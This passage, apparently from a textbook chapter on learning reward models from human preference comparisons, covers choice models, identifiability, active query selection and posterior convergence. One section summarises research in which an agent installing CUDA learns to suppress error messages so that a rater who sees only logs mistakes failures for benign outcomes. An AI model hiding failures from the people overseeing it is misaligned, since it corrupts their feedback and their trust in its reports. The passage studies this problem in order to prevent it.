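The ambiguity also arises between choice models that are both perfectly sensible. In a task with many steps, a rater who compares two clips might add up the rewards in each clip, as the standard model assumes. Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge clips by regret instead. When the outcome of each step is certain and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

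best return from the start − (reward during the clip + best return from the end).

Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a rater who compares total reward chooses at random. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so a rater who compares regret picks the first clip 98% of the time.

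A developer could also explain the 98% by supposing that the rater adds up rewards after all, with a reward of 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away from it. The totals are then 0 and −4, which also gives 98%. The two explanations make the same prediction for every pair of clips, and both rewards send the van to the right place. But if the destination moves, the first reward sends the van to the new address, while the second still penalises every step away from the old one.

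Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret always determine which policies are optimal, even if the rater never makes a mistake. Optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips the rater ranks highest show the best actions in every state. Labels based on summed reward don't guarantee this. In the previous section's icy ramp example, an error-free rater who goes by summed reward gives the same labels whether the hall run is worth 9 or 20, although the robot should try the ramp only if it is worth 20. A rater who goes by regret judges the decision regardless of how it turned out. This rater prefers even a breakdown on the ramp to the kitchen run if the hall run is worth 20, but prefers the kitchen run to even a successful trip up the ramp if it is worth 9.

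The result for very short clips applies even when the rater makes mistakes. If each clip is a single step, labels based on summed reward contain no information about the discount factor. Suppose an agent can collect 1 now or wait a step and collect 1.5. It should wait if the discount factor is 0.9, since waiting is worth 1.35, and take the 1 if the factor is 0.5. Single-step comparisons are the same under either discount factor.

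However, labels based on regret determine less about the reward function itself. Potential shaping changes the return of every continuation from a state by the same amount, so it leaves regret unchanged. In the previous section, comparing single steps showed that entering the hall earned the delivery robot nothing in itself, which would have kept it out of the dead end. If the rater judges those steps by regret, the true and shaped rewards predict the same labels, so the comparisons no longer keep the robot out. Regret labels are more informative for choosing a policy in the same environment, while noisy labels based on summed reward are more informative for recovering a reward that transfers to another environment.

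Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching a delivery game to workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each outcome in the game had a value in dollars. Reaching the destination paid $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They fitted the scale of the reward separately for each choice model, so that a poorly chosen temperature would not put either at a disadvantage. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to giving the rater's actual answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret therefore predicted the choices better, but neither model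 came close to explaining them fully.

With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The experiment covers a single small game whose rules the raters had just learned. The researchers could compare the two models fairly because they knew the reward and didn't have to infer it from the same labels.

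### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also choose based on mistaken beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only a record of the agent's work, forms beliefs about what happened, and compares the expected returns under those beliefs.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. It can run the installation normally or with a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only the log. The return is 11 for a successful installation, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden failure, and 1 for stopping after the driver. If half of all attempts succeed, the average return is 3.5 for installing normally and 3 for installing with errors hidden, so the agent should not hide errors.

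A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. If a rater who sees this log thinks the two explanations are equally likely, they value it at −2, halfway between −5 and 1, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. A developer who assumes that raters see everything then learns that hiding errors is worth 4.5 on average, and trains the agent to hide them. With these numbers, the agent stops hiding errors only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

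Lang and colleagues prove that if the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly and builds them into the choice model, the labels determine the return of every course of events up to two ambiguities. The first is the usual additive constant. The second is any change to the rewards that leaves the expected return of every log unchanged under the rater's beliefs. The second ambiguity is dangerous in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so the labels determine only the average return of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, returns of 11 and 11 fit the labels, but so do 1 for a normal success and 21 for one with the hiding command. Under the second pair, hiding errors has an average return of 8 and installing normally has an average return of −1.5.

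Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best in the environment where the raters gave their labels. It doesn't arise in a second example, where the agent installs NumPy, a mathematics package. The only two sequences of events that leave the same log are a silent success and no attempt. The other logs determine enough of the rewards to distinguish these two, so knowing the rater's beliefs is enough to recover every return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the returns.

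They tested the idea on four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. The standard method failed in all four, and the method that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a version of the CUDA example, the agent still hid its errors. One of the three successes was luck, since the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain there too. In all four tests, the developer already knew the rater's beliefs. With real people, the developer would have to learn them, and a rater who accepts an uninformative log may believe that nothing went wrong or may not much mind if something did.

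### Average quality and spread of opinion

The Gaussian reward model from the previous section gives each answer a mean m and a spread s. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that A beats B is

Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

The spreads act as a temperature that can vary by answer. Researchers use such models because raters disagree. A plain Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by moving the two rewards closer together, which makes a controversial answer look like a mediocre one.

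Suppose that two answers have the same mean of 0.5, one with a spread of 1 and the other with a spread of 2. A direct comparison between them comes out at 50%, as it would for two identical answers. Comparisons with other answers can reveal which of the two has the larger spread, but not the overall unit or the zero point. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, published in May 2026, fixes both with anchor questions, the judgements against two fixed standards described earlier. With the standards at 0 and 1, the first answer clears them in 69% and 31% of judgements and the second in 60% and 40%. If z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals the two observed rates, then

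s = 1 / (z₁ − z₂) and m = s × z₁.

For the first answer, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, which gives a spread of 1 and a mean of 0.5. For the second, z₁ is 0.25 and z₂ is −0.25, which gives a spread of 2 and the same mean.

If raters apply the same two standards to every prompt, anchor questions also determine the constant for each prompt that ordinary comparisons leave open. That is a strong assumption, because "good enough" may mean different things for a poem and a tax question. The method also assumes that an answer's quality varies in the same way whether raters judge it alone or compare it with another.

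The anchor labels in the experiments came from AI models, so the experiments don't test these assumptions on people. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, a small model trained on the MultiPref dataset scored 73% without anchors and between 78% and 82% with them. The anchors also weakened the correlation between the estimated means and spreads, as expected if they help to separate the two. But the models that supplied the anchor labels were already good at judging quality, so some of the improvement may come from copying their judgement.

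### Calibrating on a known reward

A calibration task can measure the temperature directly. Suppose a developer who knows the profits of different delivery routes asks someone to pick the more profitable of two. When the profits differ by $2, the person picks the better route 73% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 1, so each dollar adds 0.5. Suppose the same person then chooses by their own taste and prefers one route to another 88% of the time. The log-odds are now 2, so the preference is worth $4 if the temperature is the same in both tasks.

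Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this approach in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In simulated grid worlds, they measured the temperature from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated people followed the assumed choice model, the learner using the measured temperature did about as well as one given the true temperature. The temperature mattered because the learner chose from a fixed set of 1,000 candidate rewards, which limited how far the scale of the reward could compensate for a wrong temperature.

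Assuming that people are more careful than they are did more harm than the opposite mistake. Suppose there are two candidate reward functions, one in which answer A is better than answer B by 1 and one in which it is worse by 1, and the rater picks the worse answer by accident. This label favours the wrong candidate by 2.7 to 1 at an assumed temperature of 1, and by 148 to 1 at 0.2, which assumes a more careful rater. Assuming too high a temperature only makes the learner slower to draw conclusions.

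Calibration was less successful when the simulated people had systematic biases. It helped with people who ignored the distant future, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For these optimists, the best-fitting temperature varied between rewards, so a temperature measured on known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one. For some strong biases, all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well.

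Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven real users. Calibration improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made no difference for comparisons, because the users rarely got those wrong. The method requires people to adopt the known reward as their own goal, which the researchers describe as a limitation. People can follow a table of profits, but there is no such table for the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. A developer could give raters a written scoring guide, but that would measure how carefully they apply the guide, which may differ from how carefully they use their own judgement.

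### Response times and strength of preference

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times may help separate how strong a preference is from how carefully the person chooses. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of choice, noisy evidence for the better option builds up at an average rate v, which grows with the reward difference. The person answers when the evidence for either option reaches a threshold a, which is higher for a more cautious person. With the noise set to 1, the chance of picking the better option is σ(2av) and the average time is (a/v) × tanh(av), where tanh is another S-shaped function. Choices alone determine only the product av, but adding the average time makes it possible to solve for a and v separately. For example, a person with a threshold of 1 and a rate of 0.5 picks the better option 73% of the time.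 A person with a threshold of 2 and a rate of 0.25 does so equally often but takes four times as long on average.

Real response times also depend on reading speed, the length of the answers and interruptions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. A group with one comparison contributes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

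In simulations where faster answers reflected stronger preferences, the method matched a plain Bradley–Terry model with only 61% to 83% of the data. It failed on real response times from MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest the times were uninformative because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences, score several qualities and write justifications. Simpler labelling tasks might give better results.

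Two other signals in the same dataset did better. Ranking comparisons by whether the rater called the preference clear or slight raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking them by how much each comparison's four raters agreed raised the score by 3.0 points, and matched the plain model's score with about 30% fewer comparisons. However, agreement is expensive to measure because it requires several labels per comparison. It is also ambiguous in the same way as the Gaussian model's win rates, because a two-two split may mean that the answers are equally good or that the raters want different things.

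## Which comparisons carry information

How much a developer learns from a label depends on how the two answers differ, how predictable the rater's choice is, and what the other labels already cover. The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to how much the developer has learned. In the example with accuracy and brevity, a million labels on one comparison did not determine the trade-off between the two features, but a single label on a different comparison narrowed the range of possible trade-offs.

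### Comparing a fixed set of answers

Suppose a developer wants to score a fixed set of answers and treats each one's reward as a separate unknown. The comparison graph has a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that a rater has compared. As Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, the labels can rank all the answers only if this graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every pair of answers.

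Even a connected graph may not give a finite estimate. If A beats B in all ten comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap between them is infinite, because a larger gap always makes ten straight wins more probable. If B wins one of the ten, the fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. Similarly, if no answer in one group ever beats an answer in another, the fitted gap between the groups is infinite, however mixed the results are within each group.

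Each label can be drawn as an arrow from the winning answer to the losing one. Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 found that a unique finite estimate exists if and only if one can get from every answer to every other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) calls this property strong connectivity. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, connect the failure of this condition to a known problem in logistic regression, where fitted probabilities can reach 0 or 1. In practice, using a prior or stopping training early keeps the estimates finite, but the size of the gap between scores then depends on those choices as well as the labels.

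The shape of a connected graph also matters. Suppose five answers are equally good and the developer can afford 100 labels.

| How the labels are spread | Standard error of the worst-measured difference |
|---|---|
| In a line: A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, 25 labels each | 0.80 |
| In a star: A against each of the others, 25 labels each | 0.57 |
| All ten pairs, 10 labels each | 0.40 |

In the line, the developer can compare A with E only by adding up four estimated gaps, each with its own error. The line would need 400 labels to match what the last design achieves with 100.

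### The information in one comparison

A chatbot's comparison graph normally has a separate piece for every prompt. Only the reward model connects these pieces, by applying the same weights to every answer.

For the linear reward introduced earlier, write z for the feature difference φ(A) − φ(B), so that the rater picks A with probability p = σ(w·z). If y is 1 when the rater picks A and 0 otherwise, the logarithm of the label's probability is

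y(w·z) − ln(1 + e^(w·z)).

Its first derivative with respect to the weights is (y − p)z, and its second derivative is −p(1 − p)zzᵀ. The Fisher information is the second derivative with its sign reversed:

I = p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

Here zzᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is zᵢzⱼ. It records the direction in which the answers differ and how far apart they are. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label, which is highest, at 0.25, when the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. The information from independent labels adds up. As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) explain in *Reviving The Classics*, once there are enough labels, the inverse of the total approximates both the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights and the covariance of the posterior.

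In the two-feature example, the true weights are (2, −1). A hundred comparisons with a feature difference of (1, 1) have p = 73% and p(1 − p) = 0.197, so their total information is

| | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Brevity | 19.7 | 19.7 |

The two rows are identical, so the matrix has rank one and no inverse. The labels measure the sum of the two weights with a standard error of 1/√19.7, or about 0.23, but contain no information about their difference.

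Now add a hundred comparisons with a feature difference of (1, −1), where one answer is more accurate and the other is briefer. The rater picks the more accurate answer 95% of the time, so p(1 − p) is only 0.045. The total becomes

| | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.2 | 15.1 |
| Brevity | 15.1 | 24.2 |

This matrix has an inverse, so the labels now determine both weights. The standard error of their difference is 1/√4.5, or 0.47, about twice that of the sum. The developer asked both questions equally often but learned less from the second because its answer was easier to predict. Measuring the difference as precisely as the sum would take about 435 labels for the second question.

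When each answer in a fixed set has its own reward, z has a 1 for one of the compared answers, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the total information measures how much information the labels provide about the least constrained contrast. Bong and Rinaldo prove that if this eigenvalue is at least 2 ln d for d answers, the probability that the finite estimate does not exist is at most 2/√d, which is 2% for 10,000 answers.

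Language models have thousands of features, so gaps in coverage are hard to avoid. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that change some reward difference. The labels are therefore informative only within the span of the feature differences, meaning the directions formed by adding and scaling those differences. With 4,096 features and 1,000 comparisons, the labels give no information about at least 3,096 independent directions. For example, if the two answers in every pair cite the same number of sources, the labels contain no direct evidence of what a citation is worth. The prior or the starting weights must determine the reward in those directions.

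### Near-ties and obvious pairs

A comparison between two answers with similar rewards can carry little information, even though p(1 − p) is highest at 50%, because the answers may be almost identical. Suppose two answers differ in only one feature, and each unit of that feature adds 1 to the reward. If the answers differ by k units, each label carries k²p(1 − p) of information about the feature's weight.

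| Gap in the feature | How often the better answer wins | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 |

Comparisons are most informative when the reward gap is about 2.4, where the rater makes a mistake roughly once in twelve comparisons. With a smaller gap, the rater's choice is too random to show much about the feature's effect, and the developer can already predict the choice if the gap is much larger.

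A near-tie can also come from large differences that cancel. The rater in the example is indifferent between two answers when one is one unit more accurate and two units briefer. Labels on such pairs alone determine the ratio of the two weights very well, but not their scale or overall sign. Weights of (4, −2) also predict a tie, as do weights of (−2, 1), which describe someone with the opposite preferences.

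Obvious pairs have the opposite weakness. Shen and colleagues compare them to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. Obvious pairs also tend to produce infinite estimates, because their labels often all agree. At a reward difference of 6, 100 labels have a 78% chance of all going the same way.

### Choosing the next question

Statisticians studied how to choose informative measurements long before reward models existed. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the total Fisher information, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. In the example, the determinant is proportional to the product of the two questions' label counts, so a developer with 200 labels would assign 100 to each question. An A-optimal design instead minimises the average variance of the weights. It assigns about 65 labels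 to the first question and 135 to the second, to make up for the second question's predictable answers.

Both calculations can require the win probabilities, which depend on the weights the developer is trying to learn. Shen and colleagues therefore use the current estimates to choose a batch of comparisons, collect the labels, refit the model and repeat. A prior adds a little information in every direction, which keeps the determinant above zero before the labels cover every direction.

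*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a D-optimal design to choose both the rater and the question. A label from a rater with inverse temperature β carries information β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where p = σ(βw·z). For the question with a reward difference of 1, a rater with β = 2 provides about twice as much information as one with β = 1. For the question with a difference of 3, the more careful rater provides less than a quarter as much, because they almost never make the mistakes that reveal the size of the difference.

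A simpler approach, entropy sampling, picks the question whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50. It doesn't distinguish a question that is uncertain because the reward is poorly known from one that is a coin flip for the rater. Take the three candidate rewards from the first example, each with a probability of one third. They predict that the accurate long answer beats the inaccurate short one 95%, 50% and 5% of the time, so the average prediction is 50%. A pair of identical answers also gets a prediction of 50%. A label on the first pair would provide 0.48 bits of information about which candidate is right, while a label on the identical pair would provide none. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) avoids this problem by choosing the question whose answer is expected to reduce the posterior's uncertainty the most. If the posterior is roughly normal, this amounts to a D-optimal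 choice.

Some of that uncertainty may not matter. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so trying to learn every weight wastes questions. For each possible answer to a question, their method draws pairs of reward functions from the posterior that answer would produce. It then picks the question expected to leave the pairs in closest agreement. The developer decides what counts as agreement, such as ranking robot movements in the same order. In tests that included a simulated assistive robot and language data, the method did up to 85% better than the standard one at learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

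Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling near-ties when the goal is to predict which answer in each pair is better. An estimate that puts the reward difference between 1 and 5 already identifies the better answer, while a much more precise estimate of −0.2 to 0.3 does not. D-optimal designs depend only on the width of such intervals. Zhao and Jun's design divides the standard error of each difference by the size of the difference, which directs labels to the undecided pairs. This makes sense for predicting the better answer, but a policy trained on the rewards is also affected by the size of the differences.

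### Tests on language models

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The D-optimal rules, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer, gave the best and most stable results. Pairing answers to different prompts improved efficiency in most cases and helped entropy sampling the most. However, the labels came from existing reward models, which can score any two answers on one scale. A person may find it much harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a poem and a piece of tax advice.

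*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), however, found that several established rules for choosing pairs did worse than random selection. The rules picked high-quality answers, but the answers in each pair were too similar in quality to learn much from. Rules that favored a larger quality gap did better, which fits the table of gaps above.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on labels from AI judges. Their rule chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some runs of one small model, Gemma-2B, from losing general ability. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are varied enough for random pairs to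 work well. They tested only one selection rule, and win rate only indirectly measures how well the labels determine a reward.

Active selection also depends on a good estimate of the model's uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several approximations to the posterior. Active selection clearly beat random selection with three of them, including an ensemble of networks, but not with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network. With the paper's own method, active and random selection did equally well.

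### Simulated rankings and coin tosses

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. They simulated judges comparing pairs of items, such as student essays, whose true order the researchers knew. They varied the number of items from 5 to 25, the comparisons per item from 5 to 30, and the noise in the judgements, and repeated each setting 50 times.

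Three of the six selection rules were random choice, a rule that avoids repeating pairs, and entropy sampling. The other three simulated both possible answers to each question and chose the pair expected to most change the ranking, make the ranking more certain, or separate the items' estimated scores. Entropy sampling gave the most accurate rankings at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, the separation rule was more accurate, although entropy sampling still better captured how uncertain each item's rank was. Entropy sampling probably does well here because the goal is to put items in order and because pairs the model knows little about also tend to have predictions near 50%.

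A ranking can be accurate even when many pairs are never compared directly, as long as the other comparisons connect the items well. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the best rules, entropy sampling and the separation rule, covered only 49% and 66% of the possible pairs. Choosing a random pair 20% of the time raised coverage to 72% and 81% but did not improve the rankings, though the researchers' convergence theorem applies to these rules only when they include such exploration.

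Jayasinghe and colleagues also replaced some of the judgements with coin tosses. With 10 items, 100 comparisons, moderate noise and entropy sampling, the median ranking had two of its 45 pairs in the wrong order, an error of about 4.4%. The error was almost the same when 30% of the judgements were coin tosses. With entropy sampling, the error stayed at or below 5% with up to 40% coin tosses at low noise and up to 30% at moderate noise. At high noise, it exceeded 5% even with no coin tosses.

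The researchers suggest that mixing in random labels could reduce the number of human judgements needed. But a developer who knows which labels are random should do at least as well by leaving them out, so the result is better evidence that rankings can still be learned correctly when some judges are careless. It doesn't extend to the sizes of rewards, because random labels shrink the estimated differences, as they did in the two-feature example. If 30% of the labels are random, a reward difference of 2.2 is estimated as 1.3.

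### Answers that share a beginning

Developers can also change what a comparison reveals by changing how they generate the answers. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues studied this in *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). In the usual arrangement, which they call chain-based, a model writes each answer independently. In their tree-based arrangement, the model writes an opening, continues it in several ways, and branches again from each continuation. Each path through the tree is a complete answer, so many answers share a beginning.

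Qiu and colleagues treat all possible answers as points in a network. Some links come from labels, and others come from similarities already encoded in the pretrained model. The uncertainty about the reward difference between two answers depends on the paths between them, as the error between A and E did in the line of five answers. They prove that, for very diverse tasks with limited data, trees can reduce the average uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n / log log n, where n is the number of comparisons. For the same kind of task but with almost no uncertainty along the similarity links, independent answers do better. In the other cases they studied, the two arrangements are equally good as n grows large.

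They tested the arrangements on conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics, with about 20,000 comparisons per arrangement for each task. Policies trained with the tree-based reward model beat those trained with the chain-based one 74% of the time on conversation, 58% on summaries and 63% on mathematics, averaging 65%. When they used the reward models to pick the best of between 4 and 512 answers for further training, results from the tree-based model kept improving as the number of answers grew, while those from the chain-based model barely improved. Raters could also skip the shared beginnings, which reduced the average length of text to judge by about a fifth.

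The Fisher information suggests one reason why trees might help. Features that depend only on the shared beginning cancel out of the feature difference, so the label reflects what follows the branch. The experiments don't isolate this effect or the one in the theory, because the two arrangements also produced different answers to compare. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the results show that the tree-based models learned GPT-4's preferences better. The improvement might be smaller with human raters.

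## How fast the posterior concentrates

If the comparisons cover everything the developer wants to know and the raters follow the assumed choice model, more labels bring the posterior closer to the raters' true reward function. Statisticians can calculate the speed of this convergence almost exactly for a reward with a few unknown parameters, and they have useful estimates for a linear reward on thousands of features. They know very little about the speed for a language model whose parameters are all being trained.

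### How false rewards lose ground

Take two answers whose true reward difference is 1, so that raters pick the better one 73% of the time. A rival reward function puts the difference at zero and predicts 50%. Each label multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.46 if the rater picks the better answer and by 0.54 otherwise. On average, a label adds 0.11 to the logarithm of the odds:

0.73 × ln(0.73/0.50) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.50) = 0.11.

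This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. After 100 labels in the expected proportions, the odds favour the truth by about 66,000 to 1. A rival that predicts 70% has a divergence of only 0.0023, so it takes about 4,700 labels to reach the same odds against it. Rivals whose predictions are far from the truth quickly become improbable, and most of the labels are needed to separate the truth from rivals with similar predictions.

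Lorraine Schwartz turned this reasoning into a general theorem in 1965. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) states a version with three conditions. The candidates must form a compact set, which for a list of weights means a bounded region that includes its edges. Different candidates must predict different data. The prior must also give some probability to the candidates whose predictions are within any chosen KL divergence of the true ones, however small. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the truth tends to 1.

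The data must distinguish the truth from the alternatives, and the prior must give some probability to values near the truth. A developer who is certain that raters like brevity gives zero probability to the negative weight in the two-feature example, and no number of labels can change that. A very small prior probability is a much smaller obstacle. In the example above, about 125 labels offset a prior that favours the 50% rival by a million to one.

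Chan and colleagues apply the theorem to inferring what a person was trying to optimise from the decisions they made. A single decision usually fits many objectives. If the decision problems vary enough, the set of objectives that fit every decision shrinks to the true one, just as a new kind of question narrowed the candidates in the two-feature example.

### The width of the posterior

Schwartz's theorem gives no speed, but the KL divergence suggests one. If a candidate gets the reward difference wrong by a small amount δ, its divergence from the truth is about p(1 − p)δ²/2, where p is the true probability of the label. After n labels, its posterior probability is therefore roughly proportional to

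exp(−n p(1 − p) δ²/2).

This is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(n p(1 − p)), where p(1 − p) is the Fisher information in one label. More exactly, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that as labels accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance equal to the inverse of the total Fisher information. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

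Near a tie, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so the standard error of the reward difference is about 2/√n. That gives 0.2 for 100 labels and 0.1 for 400. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. Pairs in which one option is strongly preferred need more labels for the same precision.

| True reward difference | How often the better answer wins | Standard error with 100 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
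|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 2,200 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.0 | 41,000 |

The 2.0 in the last row is unreliable because, with a true difference of 6, all 100 labels will probably agree. The posterior is then skewed rather than normal. It nearly rules out small differences but barely distinguishes among large ones. How many labels are enough for the theorem to apply depends on how often the rarer answer appears.

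The theorem also implies that the prior eventually stops mattering in the directions that the labels inform. Near a tie, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 carries as much information as four labels, which is 1% of the total once the developer has 400 labels. A 95% posterior interval will then contain the true value in about 95% of datasets.

Textbook versions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem need technical assumptions about smoothness. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaces most of them with the condition that the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior are concave, meaning that they never curve upwards. The true parameter must also lie inside the region that the prior allows, not on its edge. The Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward meets the concavity condition, and so does a normal prior. The result therefore applies to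 linear rewards if the developer draws comparisons at random from a fixed source and sets aside the directions that no comparison informs, because the posterior never narrows there.

### Choosing questions in the light of earlier answers

Active selection violates the assumption that the comparisons are independent draws, because each question depends on earlier answers. Jayasinghe and colleagues, who tested selection rules on simulated rankings, also prove a theorem for this case. It covers a fixed, finite set of items, each with its own score, and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The rule for choosing the next pair may use all the earlier labels but not the upcoming one. Whatever the earlier labels were, the difference between the next label and its true probability still averages zero, so chance errors cancel out in the long run, as they do with independent questions.

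The theorem's main condition is that every pair keeps at least some fixed, positive share of the comparisons, however many labels are collected. The evidence per label against a false set of scores is the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's share of the comparisons times the KL divergence on that pair. Any false set of scores gets at least one reward difference wrong, so the minimum share guarantees that the total evidence against it grows in proportion to the number of labels. Without that minimum, the share of the pair it gets wrong could fall to zero, and the evidence might stop growing.

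A selection rule can easily violate this condition. Suppose a good essay loses its first three comparisons by bad luck, and the rule then treats every comparison with that essay as too predictable to be worth requesting. A million more labels on the other essays would leave the posterior for this one about as wide as before. Choosing a random pair 20% of the time prevents this. With 15 essays there are 105 pairs, so in the long run each pair gets at least 0.19% of the comparisons.

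Under this condition, the posterior concentrates around the true scores, and if no two scores are equal, the posterior probability of the correct ranking tends to 1. A complete ranking takes many more comparisons when some scores are close. If two essays differ by 0.1, the developer needs a standard error of about 0.05 to be 97.5% sure of their order, which takes 1,600 direct comparisons.

To get the normal shape and the 1/√n rate, Jayasinghe and colleagues also assume that the average Fisher information per comparison converges to a limit. A rule that keeps switching between two ways of dividing up its questions could satisfy the first condition but not this one.

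Sampling every pair is sufficient but not necessary. The star design from the previous section leaves out six of the ten pairs and still determines every score. Jayasinghe and colleagues identify a weaker requirement, that information grows without limit in every direction, but their proof assumes that every pair is sampled. That assumption is reasonable for a class's essays, the application they have in mind. But a set of 10,000 chatbot answers has about 50 million pairs, too many for a developer to ask about each even once.

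### Gathering on a class of rewards

When several reward functions predict the same data, the posterior can concentrate only on their whole equivalence class. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove this in *KD-BIRL* for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are an expert's demonstrations. Their method also uses demonstrations from other tasks with known rewards, such as the decisions of clinicians who wrote down their treatment goals, to estimate how likely any behaviour is under any reward.

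As the number of demonstrations of both kinds grows without limit, nearly all the posterior probability goes to reward functions that predict almost the same behaviour as the true one, provided the known rewards cover the possibilities well enough. The proof needs the same condition on the prior as Schwartz's theorem. The result gives no rate, as Mandyam and colleagues point out, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a hundred demonstrations are enough or a billion are needed.

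Experiments by Mandyam and colleagues give some idea of how fast the posterior concentrates in small problems. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, their method found better policies than its competitors with fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. On a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in one corner, the posterior mean would send an agent to the correct corner but gave wrong values to some other squares. They attribute these errors to the difficulty of estimating 25 separate rewards with their method.

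The same reasoning applies to comparisons, and here it also gives a rate. In the two-feature example, the posterior concentrates around the line of equivalent rewards at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. A hundred times as many labels of the same kind therefore make the band around the line ten times narrower.

### Thousands of features

All these theorems describe a limit, and a developer has a finite number of labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound for finite samples when the reward is linear in d fixed features. With probability at least 1 − δ,

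√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n).

Here w is the true list of weights, ŵ is the maximum likelihood estimate, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The matrix Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, where z is again the feature difference. The left side is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs that raters compared.

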